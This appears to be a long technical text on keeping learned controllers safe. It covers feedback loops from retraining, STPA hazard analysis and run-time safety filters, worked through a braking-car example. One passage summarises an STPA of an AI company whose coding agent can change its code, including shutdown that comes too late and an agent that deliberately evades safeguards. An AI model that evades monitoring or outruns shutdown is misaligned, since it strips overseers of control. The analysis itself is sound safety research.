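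### Damping the updates

A control engineer might first try damping, which means moving only part of the way towards each newly trained model. This works when the loop overshoots. Suppose a planner that predicts cut-ins closes the gap instead, so that ε = −1.1. From a starting value of 5, full retraining gives 4.5, 5.05 and 4.45, which swing more and more widely around 4.76. Moving halfway each time gives 4.75 and then 4.76.

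Damping of this kind can't stabilise a loop that reinforces itself. Moving a fraction η of the way multiplies the deviation by 1 − η(1 − ε). With ε = 1.1 this is 1 + 0.1η, which is above 1 for any positive η, so smaller steps only slow the growth. Perdomo and colleagues compared full retraining with small gradient steps in a simulation where loan applicants adjusted their records to get better scores. Both methods converged when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly.

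Hardt studies a stronger form of damping, a penalty δ on large predictions, which reduces the gain to ε/(1 + δ). With ε = 1.1 and δ = 0.5, the planner settles at 25 expected cut-ins, while the actual number is 10 + 1.1 × 25 = 37.5. The loop is stable, but the planner underestimates cut-ins by a third.

Hardt argues that the ranking of videos can stay correct even when their scores are wrong, which may be enough for a platform that only has to order them. He concludes that if clicks depend 90% on a video's position and 10% on its quality, retraining will eventually rank by quality. This holds when the feedback is equally strong for every video, but can fail otherwise. Suppose one video has an appeal of 10 and a feedback strength of 1.1, and another has an appeal of 15 and a strength of 0.5. With δ = 0.5, they settle at scores of 25 and 15, so the less appealing video ranks first.

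The policing model produces runaway feedback under conditions that Hardt's model excludes. Hardt assumes that people keep seeing every kind of item and that the model learns average outcomes. The policing software instead learns from raw counts, and an area without patrols adds nothing to those counts. Hardt's results are mathematical, and he reports no experiments.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that retraining can reach stability without any assumption about how the data respond to the model, if the developer chooses at random among the successive models. This helps with cases like the side road, where no single prediction is stable. But stability is again a weak requirement. If the planner in the diverging example could never predict more than 100 cut-ins, its predictions would stop rising at 100 and it would count as stable.

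### Measuring the feedback

An engineer who knows the gain can separate what the model caused from what would have happened anyway. In Hardt's model, three successive predictions are enough to do this. If the predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5, the ratio of the changes is 2.5/5 = 0.5, which is ε. Subtracting 0.5 × 10 from 15 then gives the ten cut-ins that would have happened anyway.

The calculation fails if traffic changes between rounds. If one extra cut-in per 100 kilometres appears before the last round, the predictions are 10, 15 and 18.5. The engineer then calculates a gain of 0.7 and expects the loop to settle at 26.7, but it will settle at 22.

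Deliberate exploration avoids this by varying the model's behaviour at random. Some cars could leave slightly larger gaps than others on the same roads on the same day, so that a change in traffic would affect both groups. Ensign and colleagues observe that a police officer who visited areas at random would learn their true crime rates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe more efficient methods, which use the full data from each trial to rule out other models without trying them. The evidence for these methods is mostly theoretical, and in some settings the trials could hurt people. The methods also usually search for the lowest loss, which may reward steering.

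### Limiting long-run effects

Developers can also limit the loop's effects directly. In the planner example, ε is the share of cut-ins that the planner causes once the loop settles. A gain of 0.9 satisfies the stability condition, but the loop then settles at 100 cut-ins per 100 kilometres, of which the planner causes 90. Keeping ε below 0.2 would hold the total below 12.5. The engineer could do this by making the gap depend less on the prediction, without changing how the planner learns.

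*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) describes a related method from 2025, Performative Risk Control, which adjusts a threshold to keep a chosen measure of risk within its limit throughout retraining. The choice of measure matters because the planner that settles at 20 would meet a limit on prediction error but could exceed a limit on cut-ins. Limits on long-run effects have the least experimental support of the remedies here, partly because testing them requires following a deployed system through many rounds of retraining.

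## How does a top-down hazard analysis decide what a learned component must do?

Safety engineers use hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, to decide what the car must never do. A limit on cut-ins, a threshold for a monitor and a range for robustness all depend on those decisions. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a form of hazard analysis that treats safety as a control problem.

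### Accidents without a broken part

The software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shut down the descent engines while the craft was 40 metres above the surface. Sensors on the legs signalled touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew that such sensors did this, but the software's requirements did not mention it. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that no component failed, in the sense that each met its requirements.

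Older methods mostly look for failures. An engineer using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists a system's parts, considers how each could fail and traces the effects up through the system. Leveson and Thomas argue that this approach suits electromechanical machines but misses accidents in which parts interact badly even though each works as specified. Software has made such interactions much harder to foresee.

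Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), attributes accidents to inadequate control. A system stays safe as long as its controllers, which include people and organisations as well as software, enforce certain constraints. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by instructing pilots, who in turn control the aircraft, and each level needs feedback from the one below. Missing feedback can cause an accident, as can a broken part. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to.

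Leveson built a method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), on this model. STPA is top-down because analysts start from harm to the people and things that matter and work down to what each component must do. Data control is also top-down, but it works from general definitions to particular systems. The two could work together, because STPA is a way to write the detailed specification that data control requires.

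### From losses to a control structure

The analysts first list the losses that the people concerned would find unacceptable. For the braking car these are death or injury (L-1) and damage to property (L-2). Next come the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough:

- H-1: The car is too close to an obstacle to stop in time.
- H-2: The car slows so abruptly that the traffic behind cannot avoid it.

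A car in H-1 has left the safe set. "Brake failure" does not belong on this list because it is only one possible cause of H-1, and naming it so early could distract the analysts from other causes. The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by negating it. The car must always be able to stop before an obstacle, and it must not slow abruptly without need.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives.

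| Controller | Acts on | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Developers | Rules, recalls | Crash reports |
| Developers | Camera network and planner | Training, release, withdrawal | Test results, fleet data |
| Driver | Planner | Switching it off, overriding it | Warnings, view of the road |
| Planner | Brakes | Applying and releasing them | Speed, distances from the camera network |

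### Four ways to brake unsafely

In the third step, the analysts take each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. STPA recognises four kinds of unsafe control action. For the planner's brake command, they might be:

| Kind | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not brake when a stationary obstacle is in the lane | H-1 |
| Given | The planner brakes hard on a clear road with another car close behind | H-2 |
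| Given too early, too late or out of order | The planner starts to brake when the obstacle is already nearer than the stopping distance | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner releases the brakes before the car has stopped, with the obstacle still ahead | H-1 |

Each entry includes the circumstances, because they determine whether braking is safe. Braking too weakly counts as the "given" kind. Analysts ask the same questions about the people in the control structure. For example, the developers might release a retrained network without testing it in rain, or withdraw a faulty one too late.

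The fourth step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. If the planner brakes too late, its software may be slow. Or the planner may work as designed but have a wrong process model, which is a controller's internal picture of the thing it controls. For example, the process model may show a clear road when there is an obstacle 30 metres away. The camera network may have missed the obstacle, reported it late or overstated its distance, or the obstacle may be beyond the crest of a hill, where no camera could see it. In other scenarios, the command is correct but has too little effect, for instance because the road is wet.

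### A number for the camera network

Leveson and Thomas use the automatic brakes of an aircraft as their main example. One of their constraints is that braking must begin within "TBD" (to be determined) seconds of touchdown. STPA identifies which numbers an engineer needs, but the engineer has to work them out from the physics of the system.

At 20 metres per second, braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. If 0.3 seconds pass between the network's report and full braking, the car covers another 6 metres. For the car to stop 2 metres short of the obstacle, the network must report it from at least 41.3 metres away.

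The other hazard increases this distance. To keep the car from braking for shadows, engineers may have the planner wait until the network has reported an obstacle in three successive images. At ten images a second, this can take up to 0.3 seconds from the moment the obstacle comes into range, which adds 6 metres. After rounding up, the constraint on the network is:

*At speeds up to 20 metres per second, on a dry, level road in daylight, the network must report every stationary obstacle in the car's lane that is at least 30 centimetres high, in every image, from a distance of 48 metres.*

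A similar calculation would limit the error in the network's distance estimates. Testers can now drive towards obstacles and record the distance at which the network first reports each one. An overall accuracy score would not measure this distance, because a network could detect 99% of obstacles but detect most of them only at 30 metres.

The required range depends on the conditions of use. If a wet road reduces the car's deceleration under braking to 4 metres per second squared, the required range rises to 64 metres. A network with a shorter range may still be acceptable if the planner drives more slowly. A range of 48 metres, for example, is enough on the wet road at speeds up to 16.9 metres per second (61 km/h). The engineers can choose between a better network and a lower speed because they derived the constraint from the safety of the whole car. A safety filter can then make the car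 obey the speed limit in use.

### Errors that begin in development

If a conventional controller misreads its sensors, an engineer can look for the faulty rule. When a network misreads an image, the cause usually lies in how people developed it:

- The data may have contained no mattresses lying on a road.
- The people who labelled the images may have marked large pieces of debris as harmless litter.
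- The training may have penalised a miss at 50 metres no more than one at 150 metres, where it matters less.
- The world may have drifted since then, for example because the manufacturer now fits a different camera.

Each of these scenarios leads to a constraint on the developers, such as a minimum number of test images for each type of debris. But if a single network turns images directly into brake commands, engineers have no distance estimate to check. They can still test when the car brakes, but they cannot easily tell whether a braking error came from a wrong interpretation of the scene or a wrong response to it.

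In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers that had applied STPA to systems that learn. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in use, and none modelled the inside of the network. To fill both gaps, Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and for the network's layers. They tried it on an emergency-braking system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The unsafe control actions they found included a developer designing a reward that leaves out a secondary goal, and a layer whose settings discard too much of the image.

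The development loops are useful, because an analysis of the car in use would find only that "the network gives the wrong signal". The loops for layers are less convincing, because a layer's settings are a design choice and it makes little sense to ask whether they come too early or last too long. Qi and colleagues' safety requirements, such as augmenting the training data, are also general advice without a number that a tester could check. They rated DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" at finding hazards, with high time and cost, and ordinary STPA as "partial", with low time and cost. They gave no counts of hazards or hours to support these ratings.

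### Letting a language model draft the analysis

Many software teams have no safety engineer and skip hazard analysis. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to do much of the analysis for an app that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 groups of stakeholders, they and the model listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

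Because the app had almost no safeguards to examine, Hong and colleagues also used the hazards to design new controllers, then checked those controllers for unsafe control actions. This showed a weakness in their first plan for monitoring the app, which relied on an operator who might stop looking at the dashboard. They proposed automatic alerts and a monthly check on the operator.

The model listed 50 hazards, whereas Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten for the whole system. One of the 50 is the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing safeguard rather than a dangerous state. Another is that the app may recommend trails in hazardous conditions, which could get a hiker killed. Hong and colleagues did not design a controller for that hazard, but they did for poor personalisation, the lack of monitoring and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. They did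 not compare the model's list with an expert's, and they warn that developers may rely too much on the model and analyse their systems superficially.

### A shutdown command that comes too late

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a generic AI company whose own coding agent can change its code. They reconstructed the company from public documents. Its control structure contains a safety and security team, software engineers and the agent. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts down an instance of the agent only after it has done harm. The warning may have waited in a queue, or the team may have recognised the danger but taken too long to get approval.

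As with the planner's late braking, the company must detect the problem, decide and shut the agent down in less time than the agent needs to do serious harm. Some figures exist for the company's response time. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, cite a 30-minute delay in OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents. But nobody has an equation for how fast an agent could do harm, like the one for a braking car, so the time limit can't yet be calculated.

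Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. With one, they searched published safety policies for missing controllers. They found a named official who could allow a model's temporary use inside the company before a full audit, but no counterpart who could restrict its use. The other, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how safeguards that work as designed can weaken in ordinary use. For example, reviewers may face more and more code while their colleagues relax the monitoring rules to save time. FRAM assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades them. All the findings come from public documents, which may omit controls that companies have in practice.

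### STPA against older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Three months earlier, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) had published a counterexample in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, which analysed a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond.

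| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed | 21 | 22 |
| After merging duplicates | 19 | 22 |
| Found by both methods | 11 | 11 |
| Found by this method alone | 8 | 11 |
| A hazard that the other method missed | The switch to manual braking fails | A false collision signal makes the car brake without need |
| Ranking of hazards | Risk scores from 1 to 125 | None |

Sulaman and colleagues count 13 hazards that both STPA and FMEA found and 9 that only STPA found. The figures in the table differ because they come from the study's mapping between the two sets of hazards, in which two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards.

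The STPA did not include the failure of manual braking, which had the highest risk score in the FMEA. The FMEA left out three hazards in which the car brakes unnecessarily, which is how the braking car would get into H-2. The STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or corrupted signals. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods complement each other.

The researchers estimated afterwards that the two analyses took about the same time. The STPA came from an earlier study, *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (Sulaman et al., 2014), which judged the effort to be moderate. A different person carried out each analysis, and the one who did the FMEA had 20 years of experience in industry, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the methods from those of the people. A defender of STPA could add that this version differed from the one in the handbook. It treated missing signals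 as hazards, whereas an analyst who started from harm to the people in the car might have thought of the manual brakes.

Other comparisons favour STPA. Sulaman and colleagues mention one that found 19 safety requirements missing from the official analyses of an air-traffic procedure, but they point out that people involved in developing STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over Functional Hazard Analysis for systems with several software-intensive parts. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied the four methods to an automatic emergency brake and discussed combining them. HAZOP, or hazard and operability analysis, is used to find ways a system could deviate from its intended design.

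### Hazards without probabilities

No camera network will report every obstacle from 48 metres, so the developers need to set an acceptable failure rate. STPA does not provide that rate, or the obstacle frequency and tolerable number of late reports needed to calculate it. Suppose the car meets a stationary obstacle in its lane once every 1,000 kilometres, and the developers will tolerate one late report in 10 million kilometres. The network may then be late for one obstacle in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 representative encounters without a late report.

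Leveson and Thomas leave out probabilities on purpose. They argue that software and people do not fail at random as worn parts do, and they describe STPA as a worst-case method. To show how wrong such estimates can be, they cite a manufacturer's calculation that the cells of an aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Carlucci and colleagues also decline to estimate likelihoods, because the public record could not support the figures.

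This argument is weaker for a camera network. Testers can count how often the network misses obstacles in a given kind of traffic and weather, so its error rate has a clear meaning under those conditions. The rate may not hold after a distribution shift, which is another reason to write the conditions of use into the constraint.

Without probabilities, it is also hard to decide what to fix first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to, but many results may rank about the same. In *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016) found 98 unsafe control actions in a research vehicle that coordinates its driving with other vehicles. They rated the resulting constraints by severity, exposure and controllability, as a car-industry standard requires, and almost all fell into the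 highest category.

### How complete is the list?

Oscarsson and colleagues found most of STPA well structured, and it quickly improved their vehicle's design. They describe the search for causes, however, as a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of any more, so its completeness depended on the participants' expertise and imagination. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards, but they argue that STPA leaves a record of these judgements for others to check. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more direct remedy, a formal structure for loss scenarios that guides beginners and helps reviewers find gaps.

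Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete". This is logically plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command has content, a starting time and perhaps a duration. But the proof does not cover the circumstances in which unsafe actions occur. If nobody thinks of a car towing a heavy trailer, the analysis will contain no constraint for one, and 48 metres will be too short. A reviewer using Thomas's structure could notice that a control loop in the diagram has no scenario for delayed feedback, but would have more trouble noticing that the diagram omits the trailer.

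The results of Sulaman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many hazards two analyses can miss. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples, multiplying their sizes and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. One analysis listed 22 hazards and the other 19, with 11 in both, so the same formula gives 22 × 19/11 = 38 hazards, eight more than the two analysts found between them. The formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, some are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

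## Can a safety filter keep an untrusted learned controller out of danger?

A hazard analysis may require that a car always be able to stop before an obstacle, but a learned planner can issue a command that breaks this requirement. A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the brakes and replaces any that would make a collision unavoidable.

Aerospace engineers call this run time assurance, and it also works when the pilot is human. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out during a hard turn in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A filter called Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

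A safety filter consists of a monitor that checks whether a proposed command is safe, a fallback that supplies a safe command, and a rule for when and how far the fallback takes over.

### The safe set and the guarantee

Let d be the braking car's distance from the obstacle, v its speed and a its deceleration under full braking. The car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so its margin is

h = d − v²/(2a).

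The safe set contains the states with h ≥ 0. Its boundary depends heavily on the brakes and the road:

| Conditions at 20 m/s | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| Braking at 6 m/s², no delay | 33.3 m |
| The same, with a delay of 0.2 s | 37.3 m |
| Wet road that halves the braking, no delay | 66.7 m |
| Wet road and delay | 70.7 m |

The guarantee applies to any set S of states that contains no failure states and that the fallback can keep the system inside, whatever disturbances occur within stated limits. At each step the filter works out which states the proposed action could lead to. If all of them are in S, the filter allows the action, and otherwise it applies the fallback. Either way the next state is in S, so a system that starts in S stays there forever.

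This short proof needs several assumptions:

- The system starts in S.
- The real next state is always among those that the filter's model predicts.
- The filter knows the current state, or a region that certainly contains it.
- The actuators can carry out the fallback's commands.
- The filter finishes its calculation on time at every step, and its own software and hardware work.
- No failure occurs between one step and the next.

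None of these is about the learned controller, so developers can retrain the planner without repeating the proof, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. Fine-tuning would invalidate a proof about the network itself. The guarantee does not cover performance, so a car that stayed parked would satisfy it.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The simplest design, the Simplex architecture, switches between the untrusted controller and a trusted one. Suppose the filter checks the car every tenth of a second and the brakes respond at once. If the planner proposes to keep driving at 20 metres per second with the obstacle 36 metres away, the car will be 34 metres away at the next check, which is enough to stop. If the obstacle is 35 metres away, the car would be 33 metres away at the next check, too close to stop in time, so the filter brakes now.

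The safe set for an aircraft near mountains cannot be written as one short formula. Auto GCAS instead simulates its fallback, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at 5g, and compares the predicted path with a terrain map. It takes over when the path, with a buffer, would meet the ground. This method defines the safe set implicitly, as all states from which the simulated fallback succeeds. To cover all future time, the simulation must end in a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as a car at rest or an aircraft circling at a safe height.

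Switching can be abrupt, and the system may flip rapidly between controllers near the boundary. Engineers can prevent this flipping by keeping the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. For example, Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

A Simplex filter is also only as permissive as its fallback. A car that can accelerate sideways at 6 metres per second squared moves 2 metres to the side in about 0.8 seconds, while travelling only 16 metres forward. If the next lane is empty, the car could swerve around an obstacle 20 metres ahead, but a filter that can only brake would treat a collision as unavoidable.

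### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds every state from which some sequence of actions avoids failure. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from failure in state x. The value function V(x) is the smallest ℓ that will ever occur if the controller keeps it as large as possible and the disturbance makes it as small as possible. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, treat this as a game between the two, in which the disturbance can respond to the controller's choice. In discrete steps, with input u and disturbance w,

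V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w))}.

A computer can start with V = ℓ and apply this rule until the values stop changing. The safe set is then the states where V ≥ 0, and the fallback is the input that achieves the maximum. In continuous time the rule becomes a partial differential equation.

For a car that can only brake, ℓ is the distance d, and V is the gap that remains after full braking. At 40 metres and 20 metres per second, V is 6.7 metres. If a downhill slope could reduce the braking to 5 metres per second squared, the worst disturbance would be that slope for the whole stop, and V would be zero.

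The usual calculation stores V on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, a simplified aircraft model with eight variables would need 10¹⁶ points.

Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trained networks for systems with up to 13 state variables. The networks learn only a non-negative correction, which the filter subtracts from the measured distance to the obstacle. The predicted safe set therefore never includes a detected obstacle, however wrong the network is. But the network can underestimate the room needed to stop. If it gave a correction of 20 metres instead of 33.3, the filter would accept a state 25 metres from the obstacle, which is too close for the car to stop. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional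 Reachability* (2022) addresses this problem by seeking formal assurances for value functions that networks approximate.

### Control barrier functions

A controller that always maximised V would brake hard however far away the obstacle was. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that engineers usually avoid this by activating the filter only near the boundary. A control barrier function instead lets the margin shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state the condition as

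dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary the margin may no longer fall at all.

If the car brakes at u metres per second squared, its margin changes at the rate dh/dt = v(u/a − 1). With α(h) = κh and a = 6, the condition becomes

u ≥ 6(1 − κh/v).

The constant κ sets how late the filter intervenes:

| Distance at 20 m/s | Margin h | Least braking, κ = 1 | Least braking, κ = 4 |
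|---|---|---|---|
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | 3 m/s² | 0 |
| 35.8 m | 2.5 m | 5.25 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

At each step the filter chooses the permitted input closest to the planner's. For a system whose motion follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, it solves

minimise ‖u − u_planner‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For the car, the solution is the planner's braking or the least permitted braking, whichever is greater.

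Finding h is the hard part. The distance d would not work as h for the car, because its rate of change is −v, which the brakes cannot alter instantly. The theorem also requires h to have a continuous derivative and a non-zero gradient on the boundary, and the filtered control input must not vary arbitrarily steeply with the state.

Under the same theorem, a system that noise has pushed out of the safe set will return to it, provided the condition can also be met outside the set. The braking car cannot meet it there. At h = −2 metres and κ = 1, the formula requires braking at 6.6 metres per second squared, but the brakes deliver only 6. This holds the margin at −2 metres, so the car hits the obstacle. If the engineer had calculated h with a braking strength of 5 instead, the real brakes could raise the margin again, but the calculated stopping distance would be 40 metres instead of 33.3.

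### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

The predictive safety filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) computes a short plan at every step, so it needs no formula for a large safe set. The plan's first action must be as close as possible to the learned controller's action, and the plan must obey all the limits and end in a small terminal set where a simple controller is known to be safe. For the car, the terminal set could be the states in which it is stopped before the obstacle.

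If the filter finds such a plan, it applies the first input and computes a new plan at the next step. If it finds none, it follows the rest of the last good plan, and then the simple controller takes over. The plan must be long enough to reach the terminal set. The car takes 3.3 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second, so a two-second plan would work only at speeds up to 12 metres per second.

When the model is inexact, the filter tightens the limits progressively along the plan to leave room for prediction errors. In the paper's simulated example, a learning algorithm swings a pendulum upright, and the terminal set extends 30 degrees either side of hanging straight down. With the paper's settings, a 20-step plan has to end within about 18.6 degrees. The pendulum reached the upright position after eight attempts without breaking its limits, whereas the learning algorithm broke them when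 it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the system stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability. The proof assumes that a plan exists at the start, that the system can correct small deviations from its plans, and that the model's error stays within a sufficiently small bound with the chosen probability.

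The four designs divide the work differently, and Schoellig and colleagues make a similar comparison of the last three:

| Design | Safe set | Work before use | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | States from which the fallback succeeds | Design and check the fallback | Test a formula or simulate the fallback |
| Reachability | The largest possible, up to numerical error | Very heavy with many state variables | Look up a value |
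| Barrier function | Usually smaller than the largest | Find h and prove its properties | Solve a small optimisation |
| Predictive filter | States from which a safe plan exists | Find a small terminal set | Optimise a whole plan |

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) places language models above such filters, as slow supervisors of a fast control loop.

### What an overestimated distance does

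All four designs need to know the state, and in the braking car the distance comes from a camera network. Suppose the filter allows for the 0.2-second delay and orders full braking when the estimate reaches 37.3 metres. If the network overestimates the distance by 5 metres, the obstacle is really 32.3 metres away. The car covers 4 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 28.3 metres for a stop that needs 33.3. It hits the obstacle at

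√(20² − 2 × 6 × 28.3) ≈ 7.7 m/s,

or 28 km/h. More generally, an overestimate of e metres gives an impact speed of √(2ae), provided e is less than the stopping distance. Even an error of one metre causes an impact at 12 km/h. Later measurements cannot help, because the brakes are already fully on.

An error in the model can be worse. If a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared instead of the modelled 6, the car hits the obstacle at 14.1 metres per second (51 km/h).

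In both cases the theorem is still correct, but one of its assumptions is false. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, therefore lists up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds among a filter's requirements. If testers can show that the network never overestimates the distance by more than 5 metres, the filter can subtract 5 metres from every estimate and start braking at 42.3 metres. But if the network misses the obstacle, as happened with a vehicle in fog in the simulations by Miao and colleagues, the filter has no distance to correct.

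Correcting a learned controller's inputs can work better than overriding its outputs. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two filters for small drones that have learned to keep apart but have degraded satellite positioning. Both filters calculate the same worst-case positions. The first overrode the drones' actions when they broke a barrier condition that looked one step ahead, and it gave no measurable improvement. The second passed the worst-case positions to the learned controllers and cut near midair collisions by 90%. The study concludes that the overrides disrupted learned manoeuvres that take many steps. However, corrected inputs help only if the learned controller responds well to them, so this approach gives up the main advantage of a filter, a guarantee that does not depend on the learned controller.

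### Tests on aircraft and robots

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Their filter continuously simulates a fallback, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees, and mixes it with the pilot's commands:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_fallback, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h)).

Far from the boundary, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. At the boundary, λ is 1 and the fallback takes over completely. The constant β sets how close to the boundary this transition happens.

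The aircraft completed all 14 tests over five flights. Some tests combined altitude limits, g-force limits and a virtual fence. The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test he pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft crossed neither. The measured g-force exceeded its limit several times by a fraction of a g, because the filter limited only the commanded g-force, using a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model.

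The filter also reduced performance. It intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against a limit. A stronger fallback would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

Since the guarantee does not depend on who gives the commands, a hostile human pilot is a reasonable substitute for a bad learned controller. The substitution is imperfect because the proof for this filter assumes a limit on how steeply the commands change with the aircraft's state, and a network might break that assumption. Fourteen successes are also too few to estimate a low failure rate.

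In tests, safety filters have made learned controllers much safer, but not completely safe. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports tests on robots controlled by networks that turn images and written instructions into movements. Its filter cut the share of runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% and 49.0% for two competing filters. The robots completed their tasks in 61.4% of runs with the filter and 62.9% without it. The share of runs that were both successful and free of collisions rose from 29.3% to 50.4%. The theorem guarantees no collisions if its assumptions hold, but more than a quarter of runs still had one, so at least one assumption must often have failed.

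A filter can improve performance when the learned controller is poor. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller completed one of five missions in 7 of 36 attempts without a filter and in 19 of 36 with a filter. Across all five missions, the filter made the drone back away from obstacles an average of 0.87 times per flight and nudged it an average of 2.05 times. The filter's barrier rule was active for about 13 seconds per flight.

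A filter can also end up intervening almost continuously. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026), a pilot and an automatic assistant control a vehicle together while the assistant has various faults. Without the filter, the faults raised the tracking error 8 to 77% above the pilot-only level. The filter kept the error within 14% of that level, but it was active 67 to 100% of the time. A filter that is active this often does much of the controlling, so the quality of its corrections matters as much as their safety.

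### When no action is safe

Constraints that are each reasonable can conflict. Suppose another car follows 10 metres behind the braking car at the same speed, with the same brakes, and its driver takes one second to react. That car needs 53.3 metres to stop, so to avoid being hit, the front car must take at least 43.3 metres, which limits its braking to 4.6 metres per second squared. If an obstacle is 40 metres ahead, the front car must brake at 5 metres per second squared or more to avoid it, so no braking level satisfies both constraints.

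Hobbs and colleagues describe two solutions for aircraft. Separate filters can deal with the most urgent danger first. They are easier to build and check, but the aircraft may cross a virtual fence while avoiding the ground. A combined filter can search for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it is much harder to build and check. If no such manoeuvre exists, the designer has to decide which limit the aircraft may break. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes hard constraints, which the spacecraft must never break, from soft ones, which it may break when there is no alternative. A filter with a soft limit on braking would brake the car at 5 metres per second squared, despite some risk of a collision from behind.

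Even a single constraint can become impossible to meet after an unexpected disturbance. The filter's optimisation then has no solution, and the filter produces no command unless it has a fallback rule. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery mode that permits violations but penalises them, to steer the system back towards the safe set. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter for a humanoid robot. When this filter predicts that no safe action remains, it aims for the least harm instead. In a demonstration, the robot regained its balance after a light push without touching nearby boxes. The paper gives no safety statistics for its demonstrations, and errors in learning rule out a formal guarantee.

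Some systems have no obvious fallback. A car can usually stop, but stopping in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Designers then need a manoeuvre that the system can continue safely, such as circling at a fixed height.

### Too much caution

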